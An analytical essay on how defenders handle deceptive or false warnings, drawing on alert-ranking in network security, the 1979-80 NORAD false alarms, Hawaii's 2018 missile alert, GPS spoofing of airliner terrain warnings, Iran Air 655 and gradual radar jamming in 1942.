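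In simulations, RADAMS reduced the risk from floods of feints by up to 20% compared with leaving every alert equally noticeable. The operators were simulated too, so the result depends on how well the model describes real people under stress. Huang and Zhu also found that the most destructive floods could be too expensive for the attacker, who has to pay for the feints.

More recent work has improved the ranking step. In 2026, Uetz and colleagues tested a risk-based ranking that ranks machines higher when they set off several different rules, so it should push a thousand identical login failures down the list. An attacker who knew the method could trigger a variety of rules on an unimportant machine, so analysts would have to test the ranking against deliberate decoys as well as ordinary false alarms.

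### Comparing the remedies

Where a cheaper response exists, it is the most useful remedy because it removes the shortage. In the larger raid, 27 interceptors would cover every flagged target and stop all nine flagged armed drones. Security teams can similarly reduce analysts' work by combining repeated alerts into one, or by asking a user to confirm a login before an analyst looks at it. Missile defence has no cheap response at present, since each new US interceptor will cost more than half a billion dollars.

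If the defender still can't respond to every flagged target, it can rank them by possible damage. Suppose two of the ten armed drones and 18 of the 90 decoys are heading for a power station, where a hit does 10 units of harm. A hit anywhere else does 1 unit, so the raid threatens 28 units in total. Firing at flagged targets at random would prevent about 9.3 units of harm, while firing first at those heading for the power station would prevent about 19.5.

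The adversary can exploit that rule by sending all 90 decoys towards the power station. The rule would then prevent only about 9.1 units of harm. Only 9% of the flagged targets heading there would be armed, so each would carry 0.9 units of expected harm, compared with 1 unit for a flagged target heading elsewhere, which would certainly be armed. The defender should therefore multiply the damage each target could do by the chance that it is armed, and update that chance as the decoys move.

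Reserving capacity protects against a flood that comes before the main attack. CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* describes Russia timing drones and decoys to coincide with missiles, which can make Ukraine use interceptors too early. Suppose the 30 decoys in the smaller raid arrive an hour before the ten armed drones. A defender who fires at all six flagged decoys has four interceptors left for the nine flagged armed drones. Holding back seven interceptors would allow seven hits. But if the armed drones came first, the same reserve would cut hits from nine to three. The size of the reserve should depend on what else could still arrive and how soon the defender can resupply.

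Random inspection is much more useful on computer networks than against drones, because a defender may have only one chance to stop a drone. On a network, an attacker who learns how alerts are ranked can keep every step of an intrusion just below the cut-off for inspection. If analysts also check 5% of the low-ranked alerts at random, an intrusion that produces 20 such alerts has a 64% chance of having at least one inspected. Analysts can also use the random sample to estimate how often the ranking misses real attacks.

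### Whether AI favours searchers or hiders

War on the Rocks' *Military Deception*, published in 2019, argued that AI could make hiding easier, although military planners have long expected better sensors and computers to make it harder. Its main reason was that a country can record its own forces in detail and use the recordings to generate convincing fakes, whereas its enemy has to learn from incomplete observations that may already include fakes.

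The article's main example was the generative adversarial network, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves in response to the other. It suggested the technique could fake the sensor signatures of important military targets. It also argued that combining data from many sensors is still error-prone, so adding sensors gives a deceiver more errors to exploit. If so, countries would become more nervous and less able to judge one another's strength.

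The argument is weaker when the searcher sees the same fakes repeatedly. Ukraine shoots down thousands of drones a month and can examine the wreckage, so it has many confirmed examples to train a classifier on. A missile defender is unlikely to see an enemy's decoys before the attack. AI also helps a deceiver more with designing a false signature than with making a balloon as heavy as a warhead. A second kind of sensor can help the searcher, as satellite images did when they exposed the fake warship tracks, at least when there is time to wait for it.

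The October 2026 article in War on the Rocks proposes deceiving the whole automated chain that detects, classifies and selects targets, as well as enemy commanders. Its author describes making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench whose status his unit didn't know. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers coming out to check it. The call deceived people, and the author acknowledges that no one has observed the proposed effect on automated classifiers.

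He expects a new decoy to work only until the enemy collects confirmed examples and retrains its classifier, which he thinks would probably not take long. He also suggests that even a decoy that fails might use up system capacity or an analyst's time. He presents both effects as hypotheses, and his company makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in both being real. A fair test would compare how many real targets the defender engages when decoys are present and when they are absent, then repeat the comparison after the classifier has been retrained.

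## Choosing a response that can be taken back

So far, the radar station has only been able to send its ships or keep them in port when a suspicious report arrives, but most defenders also have options in between. They can look again, get ready, or move people and equipment out of danger, and stop if the report proves false. A graded response orders these steps so that each needs stronger evidence than the last.

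### Check, prepare, protect, act

The US missile warning system of about 1980 is a well-documented example. Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Senate after a series of false warnings and reported their findings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Four command posts shared the work: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. When the data looked threatening or unclear, their officers conferred at one of three levels.

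| Step | At the radar station | In US missile warning | Who took part or gave the order in the US system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Point the thermal camera at the contacts | Compare data in a missile display conference | Duty officers at the four command posts |
| Prepare | Call the crews aboard and start the engines | Send bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines | The duty controller at Strategic Air Command |
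| Protect | Clear other vessels from the harbour mouth | Get command aircraft into the air | Senior officers, in a threat assessment conference |
| Act | Send the ships | Retaliate | The president, in a missile attack conference |

Very few warnings led to the higher-level conferences. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. They held four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference.

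Real objects caused two of those four. On 3 October 1979, a west coast radar registered a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, records that the radar predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon "with high confidence". In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) states that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

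Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is under way should not also manage the response. Both jobs would have to be done under extreme pressure, and they call for different considerations. Nobody the senators interviewed disagreed, but hardly anyone had studied the question formally.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the station waits for its independent thermal camera and sends the ships only if the camera confirms a raid. As before, a needless sortie does 1 unit of harm and a missed raid does 20. Sending the ships at once for all 44 reports means 35 needless sorties, an average loss of 0.80 per report. If the station waits, the camera will on average miss 0.45 raids out of nine, for a loss of 9, and wrongly confirm 0.35 reports out of the other 35, for a loss of 0.35. The average loss falls to 9.35/44, or 0.21 per report.

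But waiting also gives raiders more time. If the delay adds d units of harm to each of the 8.55 raids that the camera confirms, waiting is better when

9.35 + 8.55 × d < 35

which means that d must be less than 3. If the harm from a late response rose steadily and reached 20 after 40 minutes, the station could afford to wait six minutes.

Preparing can make a longer wait acceptable. Suppose the camera takes eight minutes to produce a result, so d is 4. Starting the engines as soon as a report arrives adds a loss of 0.1 units each time, but it lets the ships leave six minutes sooner, which cuts d to 1.

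| Policy | Missed raids | Needless sorties | Delay | Preparing | Average loss per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the ships at once | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Wait, if delay does no harm | 9 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Wait eight minutes | 9 | 0.35 | 34.2 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Prepare, then wait eight minutes | 9 | 0.35 | 8.55 | 4.4 | 0.51 |

Once the engines are running, the station needs much stronger evidence to justify sailing before the camera result arrives. Let p be the chance of a raid. Sailing at once has an average loss of (1 − p) units. Waiting loses an average of 1.95 × p units to raids, because the camera misses 5% of them, at 20 units of harm each, and the other 95% do 1 extra unit of harm each. Waiting also loses 0.01 × (1 − p) units to false confirmations. Sailing at once is therefore better only when p is above about 34%.

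Without the camera, the threshold was 4.8%. The camera raises it so much because holding back now usually means meeting the raid a little late instead of missing it. Starting the engines needs far less evidence and is worthwhile whenever p is above about 3.5%.

Reversible steps are especially useful against deception. An adversary who fakes a raid to empty the harbour gains little if the ships only start their engines. In the version of the example where responding to a deception does 6 units of harm, the station should wait for the camera unless the delay adds almost 20 units of harm to each confirmed raid, which would make the delay nearly as bad as missing the raid.

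These gains depend on the camera being independent. If the adversary has put heaters on the reflectors, waiting is slightly worse than sending the ships at once, even if the delay does no harm.

### How an adversary can exploit a cautious defender

An adversary can send fake reports and watch the harbour to learn how strong a report has to be before the crews board, how long they take, and which vessels move first. The planners of the American flights that set off Soviet radars in the early 1980s may have learned similar things. A station can run the same drill at random times to make it harder for a watcher to tell which reports caused a reaction.

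An adversary that knows the station waits eight minutes for the camera can also exploit the delay by starting a real raid closer to shore or choosing a foggy night. The officers should therefore set a time limit in advance. If the camera still shows only fog by then, the ships should go, since the original report is enough to justify sending them. However, an adversary with a smoke generator could use this limit to force a sortie by blinding the camera.

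Preparing for every report can also become a burden if there are enough false ones. In the example, starting the engines early saves 3 units on each of 8.55 confirmed raids, or about 26 in total. Each early start uses 0.1 units, so the practice stops being worthwhile after about 256 reports in the same period. The station receives 44, so the adversary would need to stage more than 200 extra deceptions. That may be easy with forged data, but it would be expensive with real boats.

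### November 1979: test data in the live system

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the error to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). A simulated attack had got into the live warning system, which automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

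An officer at the Pentagon command centre called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers there and at Strategic Air Command had noticed signs that ruled out a real mass attack. They received some sensor data directly, not through NORAD's computers. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles.

According to Brown, the officers conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm, so nobody called a missile attack conference. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD made its assessment eight minutes after the data appeared.

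Some aircraft had already taken off. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) lists ten fighters and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a plane from which the president could direct a nuclear war. The command post left without the president or the defense secretary. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed American diplomats at NATO, adds that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and that commanders recalled them within minutes.

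Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes. Brown told the president that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had increased its alert. He had an interest in making the system look safe, but his memo was secret and was written in the same month as the false alarm, so it is probably the better evidence.

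Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, so the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, is uncertain.

NORAD staff had asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors refused for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a test centre away from the live system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) puts the centre's cost at $16 million.

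### June 1980: a faulty chip

The next alarms came from a computer that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to show that the lines were working. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command falsely showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. The alternate command centre briefly showed 9,000. The only response was to start a technical investigation.

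The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer. It began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | The same display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a display conference |
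| Shortly after | The display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed, and the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers at Strategic Air Command had telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that NORAD saw no missiles. NORAD's screens received their data by another route, so the error never appeared on them. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, reports that the right people recognised the warning as false within two or three minutes. The bomber crews soon turned off their engines but had to stay in their aircraft until the alert ended.

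According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the procedures, calling one also led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no attack, yet nobody stopped the launch in time, and the aircraft took off. The National Security Archive adds that it stayed up for several hours.

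The error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Engineers had added software to catch a repeat, but it did not catch this one right away. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again. The duty officers held a display conference two minutes later, and NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays. The alert ended after 17 minutes.

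GAO lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater count only four, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, also places it below the level of a threat assessment conference.

#### What exposed the error

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers concluded that the June warnings were false because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the command posts were receiving different information.

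A careful forger could have avoided two of these signs by sending every command post the same believable report of an attack. Only the missing sensor detections would have remained, unless the forger had also corrupted the sensor data.

The senators also described an air of confusion after the officers decided that the data was wrong. They asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. That confusion is a serious weakness because an adversary could cause it on purpose. At the radar station, one officer could keep watching for new contacts while others trace the suspicious one.

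#### What the commands changed

NORAD stopped testing its lines with messages formatted as attack warnings. It also added software that traced each message from start to finish, and a screen that showed what it was sending to others, which it previously had no way to see. The command posts kept a voice line open so they could quickly identify false displays.

*3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper (Budura, 1980), explains that Strategic Air Command changed its rule so that bomber crews would no longer get ready until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or data had come directly from the sensors.

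Brown told Carter that the old rule, which was to ready the bombers on any warning, however unlikely, was necessary because the Air Force no longer kept armed bombers in the air at all times, as it had in earlier decades. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive within minutes. The new rule avoided some needless engine starts, but a slow assessment could now leave the bombers on the ground. The direct sensor data reduced that risk.

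GAO later testified that false warnings were still occurring after the changes, and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically.

### Steps that look different from the other side

Brown assured Carter that nothing irreversible had happened in June 1980 and that the precautions were not even the start of a retaliatory attack. He was right about the American procedures, but the Soviet Union could not see the intentions behind them.

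After the November alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that a false signal of nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger" (*Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, 1979). Some American officials agreed that he had a point. A State Department memo (1979) called such false alerts "not a rare occurrence" and asked whether Americans wouldn't worry if a similar Soviet alarm put a dozen planes in the air.

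According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that human safeguards were as reliable as Brown claimed. If the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Each side could then have taken the other's precautions as evidence of an attack.

A defender should therefore choose preparations that an opponent can't easily mistake for an attack. Moving command staff to a shelter is harder to mistake for one than launching bombers. The radar station could start its ships' engines without switching on the radars that aim their guns.

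### Hawaii, 2018: a warning without a cancellation

A warning to the public is hard to take back, since people act on it immediately. At 8:08 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones and televisions across Hawaii showed a false alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state had been preparing for a possible North Korean attack. If the missile had been real, people would have had about 12 to 15 minutes to find shelter.

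State officials blamed the false alert on a drill at the emergency management agency. A supervisor had phoned staff, posing as an officer from US Pacific Command. He said "exercise" before and after his message, but also told them, "This is not a drill". One employee believed him, chose the live alert instead of the test alert, and confirmed it on a second screen. The second screen could catch an accidental click, but this employee meant to send the alert. The other five workers reportedly realised it was a drill, so requiring one of them to approve the alert would probably have stopped it.

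By 8:10, the head of the state's National Guard had confirmed with Pacific Command that there was no missile. Officials cancelled the alert at 8:13, but this only stopped it from reaching phones that hadn't yet received it. The agency did not post a correction online until 8:20.

The correction reached phones as an emergency alert at 8:45, more than half an hour after officials knew the first alert was false. The governor said there was no automated way to retract it. Staff had to start a manual process and get federal authorization. Meanwhile, drivers sped along motorways and students found the university's fallout shelters locked. In a later survey, 28% of respondents said they had initially believed the first alert and 45% said they had been unsure.

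The agency needed a cancellation message written in advance, permission to send it, and staff who had practised sending it. The cancellation should also go out through the same channels as the warning, because someone who has taken shelter after a phone alert may not be reading the governor's social media.

An adversary could also send a false cancellation during a real attack. A cancellation therefore needs at least as much authentication as a warning, and someone other than the sender should confirm it with the military. In Hawaii that check took two minutes, so it would hardly have delayed the correction.

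### Whether AI would give leaders more time

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear policy researcher, argues that fabricated media and automation raise the risk of nuclear war. Others argue that AI could make nuclear warning safer by combining sensor data sooner and finding errors faster, which would give leaders more time to decide.

A fabricated video of a leader ordering an attack wouldn't pass through a warning satellite, so sensor checks wouldn't catch it, but it could still change how leaders interpret a false alarm. To use invented figures, suppose an alarm is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than at other times. If leaders start with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack, the alarm raises it to about 1%. If a fake video has already persuaded them that the chance is 1 in 100, the same alarm raises it to 91%. Sagan worried that a real crisis would have this effect.

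Automation is most dangerous when it removes the pause between steps. In 1979 and 1980, officers used that pause to compare screens and telephone one another. If software had acted on the warning immediately, it could have launched more aircraft before anyone noticed the contradiction. Pacific Command's flight is a small example of this, even though people rather than software were following the procedure.

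The same alarms partly support the more hopeful view. From the first seconds of the June warnings, NORAD's outgoing messages reported missiles that no sensor had detected. A program that compared the messages with the sensor data could have stopped the warning before any bomber crew left its barracks. But that comparison doesn't require AI, and NORAD later added ordinary software for much the same purpose. The failed software check on 6 June is also a reason not to rely on one program to catch every error.

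AI might be more useful for ambiguous detections, such as a falling rocket body or a missile test with an unusual path. But an adversary could try to disguise a real attack as one of these harmless events, so using AI to find reasons for another check would be safer than letting it dismiss a warning or start a response.

Faster analysis doesn't guarantee leaders more time to decide. If software cut the assessment from six minutes to three, their advisers might expect an answer three minutes sooner. Forces that can survive an attack would probably help more, because leaders could wait to see whether any warheads landed before responding.

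## Keeping suspicion from overriding the evidence

Knowing that an enemy can fake reports makes a defender more careful, but it can also lead the defender to let suspicion outweigh the evidence. A crew may dismiss a true warning as a trick, or treat a harmless event as hostile because an enemy could have faked the signs that it is harmless.

### How suspicion goes wrong

People usually learn from experience to dismiss warnings. If nine alarms in ten have been false, doubting the next one is reasonable. The doubt becomes excessive when it continues after the false alarms have stopped, or spreads to other alarms that are still reliable.

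An adversary can create this doubt by staging false alarms. A navy that tows reflectors past the radar station every week uses only a little fuel and teaches the crew that fast contacts turn out to be false alarms. This works even if the crew is never fooled, because correctly recognising 50 fakes in a row builds the habit of dismissing the next contact.

Football referees have a similar problem with players who fake falls. The more fakes a referee expects, the clearer a foul has to look before he gives a free kick, so some players who really were fouled won't get one.

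Distrust of innocent signs usually comes from inferring too much from the possibility that they are faked. Suppose 100 unidentified aircraft approach a warship over several years, and ten of them are hostile. All 90 harmless aircraft send a civilian radio code. If two of the hostile ones also send it, an aircraft with the code has about a 2% chance of being hostile. If all ten send it, the code no longer helps distinguish hostile aircraft from harmless ones, and the chance returns to 10%, the share of all the aircraft that are hostile.

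If an aircraft has a 10% chance of being hostile before it sends a civilian code, receiving the code can't raise that chance unless hostile aircraft send it more often than harmless ones do. The possibility that the code is fake can cancel the reassurance it gives, but doesn't turn it into evidence of an attack. An officer who thinks "of course it looks civilian, that's what they would want" has made this mistake, and it is hard to see what evidence could change his mind.

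General advice to be more suspicious doesn't help much. The John Templeton Foundation describes research by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues that applies signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work in the 1940s, to how people judge news. The theory separates sensitivity, or how well someone can tell true from false, from the threshold at which they accept a claim. The researchers conclude that people are quite good at telling true from false, but partisan bias more often makes them reject unwelcome truths than accept welcome falsehoods.

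The finding comes from people reading political news and may not carry over to radar crews, whose job is different, but the distinction between suspicion and skill at recognising fakes still applies. Telling a crew to be suspicious raises its threshold for believing a report without making it any better at telling which reports are fake.

### What a sceptical filter costs

Suppose a system produces 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are real. Its designers add a filter that removes 90% of the false alarms and 30% of the real ones.

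| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Alarms the filter passes | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| Alarms the filter removes | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |

The crew now receives 160 alarms instead of 1,000, and nearly half of them are real. But the filter has hidden 30 threats. It prevents 810 needless responses, or 27 for each threat it hides, so it does net harm if missing a threat is worse than making 27 needless responses.

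The action threshold also determines whether a system should use this filter. The alarms that the filter removes have a 3.6% chance of being real, or about one real alarm for every 27 false ones. That is below the radar station's original threshold of 4.8%, so the station would benefit from the filter. The same filter would be harmful in a system that warns pilots about mountains, because a crash is far more than 27 times worse than an unnecessary climb.

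The gain at the radar station could also disappear if an adversary learned which features the filter uses to identify fakes. If real raiders imitated those features and the filter removed 60% of real alarms instead of 30%, it would prevent only 13.5 needless responses per missed raid. The crew might not notice the change, because they would see fewer alarms and the filter would have removed most of the real ones.

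### False terrain warnings in airliners

Airline pilots have had frequent false alarms since late 2023, mostly because armed forces near war zones broadcast fake satellite navigation signals to misdirect drones and missiles, and passing airliners receive them too. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which 950 pilots, controllers and engineers helped write, found no attack aimed at a civilian aircraft.

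#### How the error reaches the warning computer

A modern terrain warning system combines two methods. The basic method uses a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground by bouncing radio waves off the surface. The system then compares that height with the position of the flaps and landing gear. Spoofing does not affect this method.

The enhanced method checks for hazards ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain, runways and obstacles. If the satellite position is missing, the system can take its horizontal position from inertial navigation, but according to OPSGROUP it still relies on satellite data for altitude. If a spoofed signal gives a false altitude, the system may wrongly detect an imminent collision with a mountain and warn the crew to pull up.

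Tong and Churchill (2024), in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*, describe a Boeing 777 that received a "pull up" warning at 32,000 feet over Pakistan, higher than any mountain on Earth. The same warning sounded on a Boeing 737 near Tel Aviv in July 2025 after both its GPS receivers failed, according to *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again* by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation.

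False warnings can also start long after the aircraft has left the spoofed area. *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (Clausnitzer, 2024), a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes flights on which everything seemed to return to normal before the alerts began. IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that satellite receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference.

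Pilots can tell the flight management computer to ignore satellite positions, but the terrain warning computer keeps receiving the false data. OPSGROUP found that many pilots wrongly believe this setting protects the terrain warnings too.

#### How many flights it affects

The latest counts are of interference, which is much more common than false terrain warnings. In the April 2026 CNN article *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt reports that interference affects about 900 flights a day, a figure from Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks the interference.

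OPSGROUP gave a higher figure of 1,500 spoofed flights a day for the summer of 2024. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the problem is easing, since the two counts may use different definitions. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, a July 2026 bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, still describes the interference as growing in intensity and sophistication.

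Aircraft on long routes encounter more satellite navigation interference. *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers’ Perspective*, a Boeing presentation (Murphy, 2026), covers 305,510 flights by 777s and 787s between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30% of the flights showed symptoms of interference. Most of these only lost the signal, but 19% of the affected flights had symptoms of position error, which include shifts in altitude. This smaller group, about 17,000 flights or 6% of the total, is a better guide than the 30% figure to how many aircraft could have received false terrain warnings.

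Most spoofing incidents don't appear in crew reports. The RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), quoting Aviation Week, gives EASA's figure of about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, and says the true number may be 50 times higher. That would be about 820 a day, close to Figuet's count.

Controllers at one air traffic control centre filed 595 reports of spoofing between January and July 2024, according to OPSGROUP. They also filed 36 reports of terrain warnings and eight of climbs that the crew had not agreed with them, all caused by spoofing. The number of terrain warning reports was about 6% of the number of spoofing reports. The real share may be higher, because controllers learn of a false warning only if the crew mentions it or the aircraft does something unexpected.

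#### What pilots' organisations say about habituation

Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, told CNN that false warnings were "becoming normalized" and that pilots might lose trust in critical safety systems. In The Irish Times' *‘You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems.’* (2025), the vice-president of the Dutch airline pilots' association raised a similar concern about pilots getting used to the interference. He considered a missing warning as dangerous as a false one.

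OPSGROUP reports that false alerts are so common that crews now distrust alerts and react late. It fears this distrust will spread from the enhanced warnings to the basic ones, which spoofing does not affect. Some crews had missed other valid alerts among the false ones. Others described "spoofing fatigue" and had stopped reporting incidents, which makes the official counts less reliable. OPSGROUP's later article, *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows*, adds that many crews now switch off the enhanced warnings.

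The FAA has the same concern. Its 2026 guide for pilots, which Hunt quotes, warns that trust in cockpit systems "can be difficult to regain" once pilots lose it. The RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) notes that the FAA guide lists delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects.

This is good evidence that pilots are worried, but weaker evidence of how much their reactions have changed. About 70% of the nearly 2,000 crew members in OPSGROUP's survey rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme, and worried pilots were probably more likely to answer. OPSGROUP lists ignored genuine warnings as a risk but doesn't give a count. Simulator tests could measure the effect by timing pilots' responses to a genuine warning with and without a run of false ones beforehand. Hay himself described the interference as an operational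 headache that passengers need not worry about.

#### Why obeying every warning is also dangerous

An emergency climb can put an aircraft in the path of another one. EASA reports that some false terrain warnings have led to steep climbs without coordination with air traffic control. Cockpit systems also give terrain warnings priority over traffic alerts, so a crew responding to a false terrain warning may get less help avoiding other aircraft.

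A sharp climb at cruising altitude can bring the aircraft close to a stall, because the air is thin and the engines have little power to spare. OPSGROUP describes crews who saw their speed fall rapidly into the red zone of the display. The climb could also injure passengers and cabin staff who aren't wearing seatbelts.

Clausnitzer puts the pilot's choice bluntly: ignore the warning, or carry out the mandatory evasive manoeuvre. Neither is safe as a universal rule.

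#### What regulators advise

EASA's non-binding July 2026 bulletin recommends that crews cross-check their position, as IATA also advises, compare satellite time with another clock, follow the manufacturer's instructions and report anything unusual. It also gives pilots a new radio call, "GNSS PULL UP", for when they climb in response to a terrain warning during interference. The controller can then warn other aircraft nearby.

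The radio call addresses the danger of collision, but pilots still need to know when to believe the warning. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) lists shared procedures for false terrain warnings as a task for 2026, which suggests that airlines still followed different rules. OPSGROUP advises switching off the enhanced warnings at cruising altitude if the airline allows it, and planning before departure how to respond to a warning during approach.

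#### One airline's rule

A manager at a European airline described a stricter rule to the news agency AFP, in a report carried by TRT World. Crews must obey the first warning, even though they can usually tell quickly that it is false, and then analyse what happened. If they found no danger and the warning sounds again, they may switch it off because other systems remain active.

The rule spares crews from deciding in a few seconds whether a mountain is really there, and it keeps them in the habit of responding. They can silence an alarm only after they have looked for danger and found none, not just because it irritates them.

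A mandatory climb after a terrain warning makes most sense near the ground. If hitting terrain is 10,000 times worse than climbing needlessly, climbing is justified when the chance that the warning is true exceeds 0.01%, and a crew descending through cloud can rarely rule out a chance that small. At 32,000 feet, the pressure altimeter, which doesn't use satellite signals, already shows that the aircraft is above every mountain, so a mandatory climb adds risk for almost no benefit.

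The analysis can also go out of date. A crew that finds no danger over the sea may be approaching a mountain airport an hour later, with the enhanced warnings still off. Permission to silence an alarm should therefore apply only to the area the crew has checked.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, about seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The cruiser's crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook it for an F-14 fighter.

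The US Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the ship's recorded data. Crew members said they had seen a radio code they associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings showed that the airliner had sent only a civilian code. The operator's equipment was probably still pointed at the airfield and picked up a military aircraft there.

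In the last minutes, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending and picking up speed, as it might in an attack. According to the recordings, it was climbing steadily.

The crew also had evidence suggesting that the aircraft was not hostile. An officer told the captain that it might be commercial. Someone checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The aircraft seemed suspicious because it didn't answer the ship's radio warnings, but the ship sent many of them on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor.

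Fogarty attributed the error mainly to the crew's expectations. Intelligence had told them that F-14s were at Bandar Abbas, and after the report of a military code, some of them were convinced they were tracking one. The investigation called the result "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they already believed. Crew members reported that the climbing aircraft was descending, rather than suspecting that its climb was a trick.

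Fear of disguise played a smaller part, and there is much less evidence that the crew discounted reassuring signs for this reason than that it misread them. Military aircraft can send civilian codes, so the airliner's code could not prove it was civilian. The ship detected no fighter radar, but a fighter can fly with its radar off. These are fair reasons to give reassuring signs less weight, but they are not evidence of an attack.

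The memory of an earlier missed threat probably mattered too. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire back. A captain in the same waters a year later had good reason to fear waiting too long.

The Navy was investigating its own ship, so its judgement of the officers deserves some caution. The recordings are stronger evidence than anyone's testimony, because they preserve what the ship's sensors received before the crew interpreted it.

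### When the baseline moves

An adversary can also make a detector less likely to raise an alarm by changing the baseline it treats as normal. In February 1942, two German battleships and a heavy cruiser sailed from Brest to Germany through the English Channel, past British coastal radars. R. V. Jones, a wartime British scientific intelligence officer, explains in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978) that the Germans had increased their jamming of the radars gradually, so that the operators got used to it.

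When heavy jamming covered the ships' passage on 12 February, the British were slow to see it as a sign of something unusual. Other failures helped the ships escape notice, including broken radar sets on the aircraft meant to watch for them.

Software that learns from recent data can make the same mistake. Suppose a detector tracks a radar's noise level, which is normally 100 units. It raises an alarm if today's reading is more than 20 units above its baseline. At the end of each day it updates the baseline:

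new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's reading

If an adversary suddenly doubles the noise to 200, the reading is 100 units above the baseline and the alarm sounds. If the adversary instead adds one unit a day, the baseline rises too. The gap grows towards 10 units but never exceeds that, because at 10 units the daily update also raises the baseline by one unit. After 100 days, the noise has doubled without setting off the alarm.

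Also comparing the noise with a fixed reference would expose this. If the detector also raised an alarm whenever the noise was more than 30 units above its original level, it would do so on day 31. But normal conditions change with the seasons or new equipment, and a fixed reference will then produce false alarms. Someone has to decide when to reset it, and should do so only after finding out why the level changed.

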